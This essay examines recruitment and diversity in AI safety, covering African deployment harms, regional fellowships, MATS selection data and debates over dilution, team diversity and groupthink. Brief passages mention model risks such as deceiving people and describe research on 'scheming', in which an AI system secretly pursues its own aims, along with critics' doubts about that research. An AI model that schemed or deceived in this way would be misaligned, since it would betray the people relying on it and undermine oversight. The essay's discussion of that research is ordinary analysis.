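*Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) separates model risks, such as deceiving people or helping to build biological weapons, from deployment risks, which depend on where people use a system. For example, a credit-scoring system may shut informal workers out of loans, or a welfare system may leave people no way to appeal. Medical translation software has rendered "antibiotics" as "insecticides". A model could pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still cause such harms in a country with weak courts and regulators.

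Segun and colleagues also take a broad view of AI risk, which includes election deepfakes and terrorist use of AI as well as electronic waste, water use and the loss of call-centre jobs. Many people in AI safety would call much of this development policy or AI ethics. They may think it important and still object that catastrophic risk is a specific problem with few people working on it, and that a field that takes responsibility for every harm from AI will have less money and attention for the worst ones.

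The practitioner in Ibadan agrees that using AI to improve crop yields or diagnose disease is valuable but is not AI safety. The practitioner does, however, see an alignment problem in the values that models learn. Developers train models partly on human ratings of their answers, so if most raters are Western, a model may learn ideas about mental distress or proper behaviour that are wrong in West Africa.

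This reply works for some of the disputed cases but not all. Unsafe answers in neglected languages and weak control over powerful systems clearly belong to AI safety, but electronic waste belongs only if the term covers nearly everything that AI affects. Biased ratings fall in between. They are an alignment failure, but probably not one that leads to catastrophe, and the remedy is to hire more raters and testers from West Africa, which a fellowship in Berkeley wouldn't do. The dispute is also only about which problems to fund. However it is settled, the field may be overlooking capable people in Nairobi or São Paulo, who may want to work on the same problems as researchers in London.

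### What regional programmes have achieved

ILINA shows that a programme outside the hubs can keep a narrow focus. It combines a seminar for recent African graduates with mentored research on AI and global catastrophic risk, according to Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, an appeal for money to pay each fellow $12,000. The appeal credits ILINA with helping Africans into leading fellowships and governance organisations, but doesn't give a number. That number matters because a programme like this can give a capable outsider an AI safety referee, and MATS applicants who had one were twice as likely to be ranked.

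Larger efforts tend to cover AI governance more broadly. A pan-African governance fellowship has produced 55 graduates, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria*. The Global Center on AI Governance and the University of Cape Town won a multi-year grant for an African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security. The University of Cape Town's *Impact & Outcomes* lists training for more than 20 researchers from at least seven countries and at least six publications, but it is unclear whether these are targets or results.

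There are even fewer figures on people elsewhere. Organisations from India, Africa and Latin America launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI in Delhi in February 2026 (Digital Watch, *Towards a Safer South: Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, 2026). The network announced five projects, including tests of AI in many languages and a classification of harms to women, but gave no number of trainees. In Latin America, the Brookings panel pointed to laws more than careers, especially a Brazilian bill with detailed rules for assessing the impact of algorithms. For South-East Asia, the panel offered proposals for cooperation but no results from training programmes.

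The clearest evidence on cost comes from Cape Town. A cooperative AI fellowship there needed about $20,500 per fellow, and had money for six fellows and room for up to nine more, according to Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*. MATS pays a $19,200 stipend for twelve weeks and also covers travel, housing and meals, so a place in Cape Town is probably much cheaper, unless that fellowship is much shorter. The Cape Town fellows did technical research. One project, described in Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, tested whether AI agents share private information at the right times. The organisers also intended the programme for foreign researchers whom visa rules keep out of Britain and the United States, so it could be an alternative for a Nigerian who wins a place at MATS but can't travel to Berkeley.

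## Whether wider recruitment improves or dilutes research

Someone can accept that AI safety overlooks capable women and capable Africans and still doubt that the field should recruit more widely. They may worry about dilution, a fall in the average quality of research or in standards of reasoning as more people join.

### The case for staying selective

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. Their organisations had plenty of talented juniors to choose from but too few senior researchers to supervise them. Mentoring gets worse when a senior researcher takes on too many people, so even well-funded organisations look for people who can work alone from the start. The interviewees expected AI to raise hiring standards further. Juniors often accept badly designed AI-written code that senior engineers would notice, and the interviewees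 expected their organisations to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years.

These are impressions from conversations, few of which concerned governance. Some large organisations also had senior staff to spare but couldn't hire because of internal limits on headcount. Still, the main point is plausible, and it is awkward for programmes that bring in beginners, because another hundred newcomers will do little good if nobody has time to supervise them. The same shortage is a reason to search more widely for experienced people, such as a professor in São Paulo who could supervise others within a year.

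Selectivity also matters more if a few researchers produce most of the value, though nobody seems to have measured whether this is true in AI safety. If it is, the field should choose strictly but search as widely as it can, because missing one exceptional person would mean losing a lot of valuable research.

### A wider pool and a lower bar

Recruiting from more places needn't mean accepting weaker people. Suppose a fellowship has 100 places and 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 would do strong work. A publicity campaign brings in another 1,000, of whom only 60 would. The average applicant is now weaker, but if reviewers could recognise strong applicants perfectly, they would have 160 to choose from, and the fellows would be better than before.

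Reviewers make mistakes, which strengthens the worry about dilution. Suppose they pass 80% of strong applicants and 5% of weaker ones. Before the campaign, 80 strong applicants and 45 weaker ones pass, so 64% of those who pass are strong. Afterwards, 128 strong applicants and 92 weaker ones pass, and the share falls to 58%. If the fellowship fills its 100 places at random from this group, it gets about 58 strong fellows instead of 64, even though the standard for passing hasn't changed. The loss disappears if the newcomers are as strong on average as the earlier applicants. It may also disappear if reviewers can rank the people who pass and so raise the standard as the pool grows.

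The additional women who applied to MATS seem to have been about as strong as other applicants, at least in the reviewers' judgement, since women passed at nearly the same rate as men while their share of applicants rose. MATS also had more acceptable candidates than places. In cohort 10, it waitlisted 63 applicants whom mentors had ranked, one for every two offers it made. Extra applicants took little of the mentors' time, since language models did the early sifting and only 804 of the 2,203 applicants reached the mentors.

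### What mentors' scores show

A MATS mentor evaluation combines marks for skill in the subject, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims. MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* compares these scores over time, and its *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* examines how well applications predicted them. In the table, women's share counts only applicants who gave a gender.

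| Cohort | Fellows scored | Average score | Scored 8 or more | Women among applicants | Variation in scores explained by applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 95 | 7.20 | 22% | no figure | no figure |
| 7 | 76 | 7.34 | 33% | 24% | 8% |
| 8 | 106 | 7.16 | 25% | 27% | 34% |
| 9 | 93 | 7.52 | 40% | 29% | 26% |

The scores show no decline, but they can't settle whether admitting more women dilutes research. By MATS's counts, women made up 31% of the men and women who passed the bar in cohort 7, 22% in cohort 8 and 32% in cohort 9. Cohort 8 also had the lowest average score, but three cohorts are far too few to support a conclusion. Even if women scored a full point lower than men, the rise of ten percentage points in their share between cohorts 8 and 9 would have lowered the average by only 0.1, too little to distinguish from the ordinary variation between cohorts. Comparing men and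 women who had the same mentor would be a much better test, but MATS doesn't seem to have published such a comparison.

Mentors' standards may also have shifted. A mentor used to excellent fellows might give a 7 to work that would once have earned an 8, and more generous marking could hide a decline. The four marks are also less informative than they look. MATS found that a single factor accounts for 60–70% of the variation in them, probably because mentors form one overall impression and base every mark on it.

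One critic on LessWrong thinks a different kind of dilution is under way. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, as it became a route into some of the best-paid jobs in technology. The critic fears that it now attracts people who are good at machine learning but don't care much about catastrophic risk, and that mentors rate them highly because more of the mentors want machine-learning skill. Someone from MATS agreed that mentors increasingly value research execution over knowledge of strategy, but thought this was good. If the critic is right, the cause is money and prestige rather than outreach to women or people in poorer countries, so turning those groups away would not fix the problem.

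### How well can anyone pick the best?

MATS sums up its results by saying that applications explain less than 25% of the variation in mentor evaluations. Its figures for cohorts 8 and 9 are higher, but they probably overstate how much applications explain, because with so few fellows even random measures would appear to explain some of the variation. The cohort 7 analysis apparently used five measures for 57 fellows, and five random measures would explain about 9% of the variation on average. The later analyses apparently used nine measures for 67 and 55 fellows, where random measures would explain about 14% and 17%.

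The coding test was an even worse predictor of fellows' performance. According to MATS, a randomly chosen successful applicant in cohorts 7 to 9 outscored a randomly chosen unsuccessful one on the test 70% to 78% of the time. But among fellows, coding scores had almost no relationship with mentor evaluations, with correlations of -0.11, -0.18 and +0.02. MATS treats this as strong evidence against using the test in selection.

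The evidence is weaker than this suggests, partly because of range restriction. Weak coders get in only if they have other strengths, whereas good coders can get in with less knowledge of AI safety. In cohort 8, coding scores correlated at -0.33 with mentors' marks for that knowledge, as one would expect if strength in one had made up for weakness in the other during selection. The coding test could therefore be useful across all applicants and still look useless among fellows.

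Later publications are another measure of success. In MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?*, models based on applications ranked a fellow who went on to publish above one who didn't about three times in four. But MATS tested each model on the same 21 to 87 fellows used to build it, which overstates how well it predicts. For the two latest cohorts, the best predictor was a reviewer's score for the applicant's earlier publications. That score partly reflects who had already had the chance to publish, so relying on it would favour people with good connections.

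MATS concludes that reviewers can identify people who are unlikely to succeed, but that ranking within the top fifth is largely guesswork. According to Wise, EA organisations tend to say that their first choice for a job was much better than their second. They may be right about senior posts, where candidates have longer records, but the MATS data make such confidence hard to justify for early-career researchers. A programme for these researchers would then lose little by considering variety when it chooses among its best candidates. However, as Wise understands the law, employers in the United States and Britain can't use race or gender as a criterion in a final hiring decision, except perhaps under a formal affirmative action plan in the United States or to break a tie between equally qualified candidates in Britain. This restriction doesn't apply to choosing someone because she trained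 in a different subject.

### Welcoming people and criticising them

Research depends on colleagues telling each other when a result is wrong. Some people fear that colleagues will do this less in a field anxious to seem welcoming, which would be another form of dilution.

The EA community had a long argument about this in 2019. *Making Discussions in EA Groups Inclusive*, written anonymously by ten members of underrepresented groups, lists debates they had found alienating, such as whether evolution has made women less competent in some areas or whether races differ in IQ. It asks people to think about when and where to hold such debates, without proposing a ban, and argues that avoiding a topic can sometimes bring a group closer to the truth by keeping people whose knowledge it needs. In a poll of a Facebook group for women and non-binary people in EA, 47 of 52 respondents had at some point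 felt put off by such a discussion, and 27 of 51 had reduced their involvement in some part of the community. The piece acknowledges that such a group may attract people who feel alienated, while those who had left EA completely couldn't vote.

Opponents replied that rules against certain topics tend to grow, and that the movement would lose its most independent thinkers. They thought that people who leave over a discussion are, on average, less committed and less able to reason calmly. They also noted that AI safety sounds outrageous to most people at first, so nobody can be sure which questions will matter. *A Response to Making Discussions in EA Groups* took a middle position. It accepted making some topics unwelcome, and described a long-standing wish to keep religion out of EA discussions, but expressed concern that the proposals would sacrifice important values without making marginalised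 people feel welcome.

The opponents offered no data on who leaves, and the poll doesn't fit their claim well, since the people who had cut back were still involved enough to answer. The conflict is also smaller in AI safety than either side's examples suggest, because an interpretability team needs to criticise experiments but doesn't need to debate race and IQ.

The harder case, criticism of weak evidence, came up in the Athena discussion. Few people defended the studies of 7 and 74 participants that the announcement had cited. But one woman wrote that the long rebuttals, and a challenge to the founder to bet on her own success, would discourage her from starting a project in the field. A critic replied that this was the only topic on which people object to criticism they admit is correct. Both had a point. The criticism corrected a real mistake, which a shorter critique would have done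 just as well, but it also put off someone the field might have wanted.

### Do mixed teams have better ideas?

Athena's announcement relied on the perspective argument, which is that people of different backgrounds notice different problems and so make research better. Several supporters of the programme didn't believe this argument. The announcement linked to a magazine article about male researchers who had overlooked women's needs, for example in seat-belt design. A critic replied that AI systems are neither male nor female, so understanding women would not help with most technical alignment work. Another commenter answered that half of the people affected by AI will be women, and that a mostly male team might leave their needs off its research agenda, as the seat-belt researchers had.

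The researcher who had spent five years in AI safety thought the answer depends on the topic. She didn't think background mattered either way in "fundamental" work, such as interpretability or decision theory, but thought it could help a lot in "applied" work, such as designing meaningful tests for AI models or handling disagreement among the people who rate a model's answers. This seems right, and it fits the case of testers in South-East Asia who know how scam centres operate. It also means the perspective argument is weakest in interpretability, where interest among MATS applicants skewed most male.

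Another commenter suspected that any benefit comes from the subjects people study, since more women train in biology and psychology. A critic agreed this was possible but said Athena should then favour applicants from those subjects. Short, Athena's founder, replied that she expected more diversity to produce more ideas, but that the programme was mainly meant to support qualified women who might otherwise leave.

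The evidence on teams in general is much better. *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) combines 2,638 results from 615 reports in many countries and languages. The last column of the table converts each correlation into the chance that the more diverse of two randomly chosen teams performs better, assuming diversity and performance each follow a bell curve.

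| Kind of diversity | Correlation with performance | Chance that the more diverse team does better |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic (such as gender, age, nationality) | 0.014 | 50.4% |
| Cognitive (such as degree subject, values) | 0.020 | 50.6% |
| Job-related (such as role, years in post) | 0.042 | 51.3% |
| All kinds, in research and development teams | 0.058 | 51.8% |

These averages are positive but tiny, and the underlying correlations vary widely. For demographic diversity, an estimated 80% of true correlations lie between about -0.18 and 0.21, so it may help some teams noticeably and harm others. The link was stronger in creative work for job-related and cognitive diversity, but not for demographic diversity. Even the small demographic figure may be too high, because studies that found significant harm seem to have been less likely to be published. The correlations are observational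 and don't show that diversity caused the difference. The data also fit AI safety poorly, since 43% of the results concern top management teams.

Wallrich and colleagues suggest that the link with gender may exist because organisations that hire more women make better use of the available talent. If so, the link supports the talent argument, since the gain would come from hiring better people rather than from having a mix of genders.

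*Gender-diverse teams produce more novel and higher-impact scientific ideas* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2022), a study of 6.6 million medical papers from 2000 to 2019, looks more encouraging at first. It counted a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that researchers rarely cite together. Among large teams, 48% of papers by mixed-gender teams were novel, compared with 44% for single-gender teams, and 10.2% were among the most-cited 5% of their year, compared with 8.9%.

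That last difference means mixed teams were 14.6% more likely to write a highly cited paper, but the correlation is only about 0.02, similar to that in the meta-analysis. Yang and colleagues call their study noncausal. Mixed teams also had more varied expertise and wider networks, and adjusting for these reduced the advantage without removing it. Medicine may also be a favourable case because male and female bodies differ in ways that matter to the research, although the researchers report similar average results across the sciences.

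Mixed teams did slightly better on average, so the two studies don't support the fear that wider recruitment dilutes research. But neither study supports accepting a weaker researcher to make a team more mixed.

### Groupthink

A close-knit field may have more to gain from new perspectives than an ordinary research team. Transformer's article on insularity describes researchers and funders who live, work and date within the same small circles. Many depend on the same few donors, above all Coefficient Giving, which has given groups working on advanced AI more than $205 million since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. When David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers why they didn't publish in mainstream venues, a common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

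The article gives two examples of what this may have led to. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated funders. Language-processing researchers complained that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream work and reinvent existing methods. The second example is research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. Critics compared it to the ape language studies of fifty years ago, whose researchers saw what they hoped to see. The critics also noted that most of the papers came from a small, overlapping group of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon.

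None of this proves groupthink. Researchers may crowd into one area because it is the most promising. The comparison with apes is a warning about research methods, not evidence that AI systems don't scheme. The reinvented methods are the clearest sign of a problem, because outsiders could see something that insiders had missed.

Demographic variety alone would probably not prevent shared blind spots. A woman who studied computer science at Stanford, learned about AI risk on LessWrong and lives on a grant from Coefficient Giving is likely to have much the same blind spots as a man with the same background, though there may be other good reasons to recruit her. Someone who reached the field by another route, perhaps as a regulator in Nairobi, is more likely to question its assumptions.

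Disciplinary variety addresses the two examples more directly. A language-processing researcher would have recognised the old methods, and a primatologist would know how the ape studies went wrong. But hiring practices hinder this variety. The people MATS interviewed put great weight on references from researchers they trusted and on "research taste", the ability to choose promising directions. Insiders judge that taste, so a candidate who thinks the field's most popular direction is a mistake may seem to lack it.

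The field can get outside review without hiring anyone. Ordinary peer review is slow, and in computer science it is often poor, with overworked reviewers handing papers to ChatGPT. An organisation in a hurry could instead pay two or three specialists from other fields to check a draft for mistakes within a fortnight. That would cost less than a new fellowship and would catch some errors even if the field remained as male and as concentrated in a few cities as it is now.
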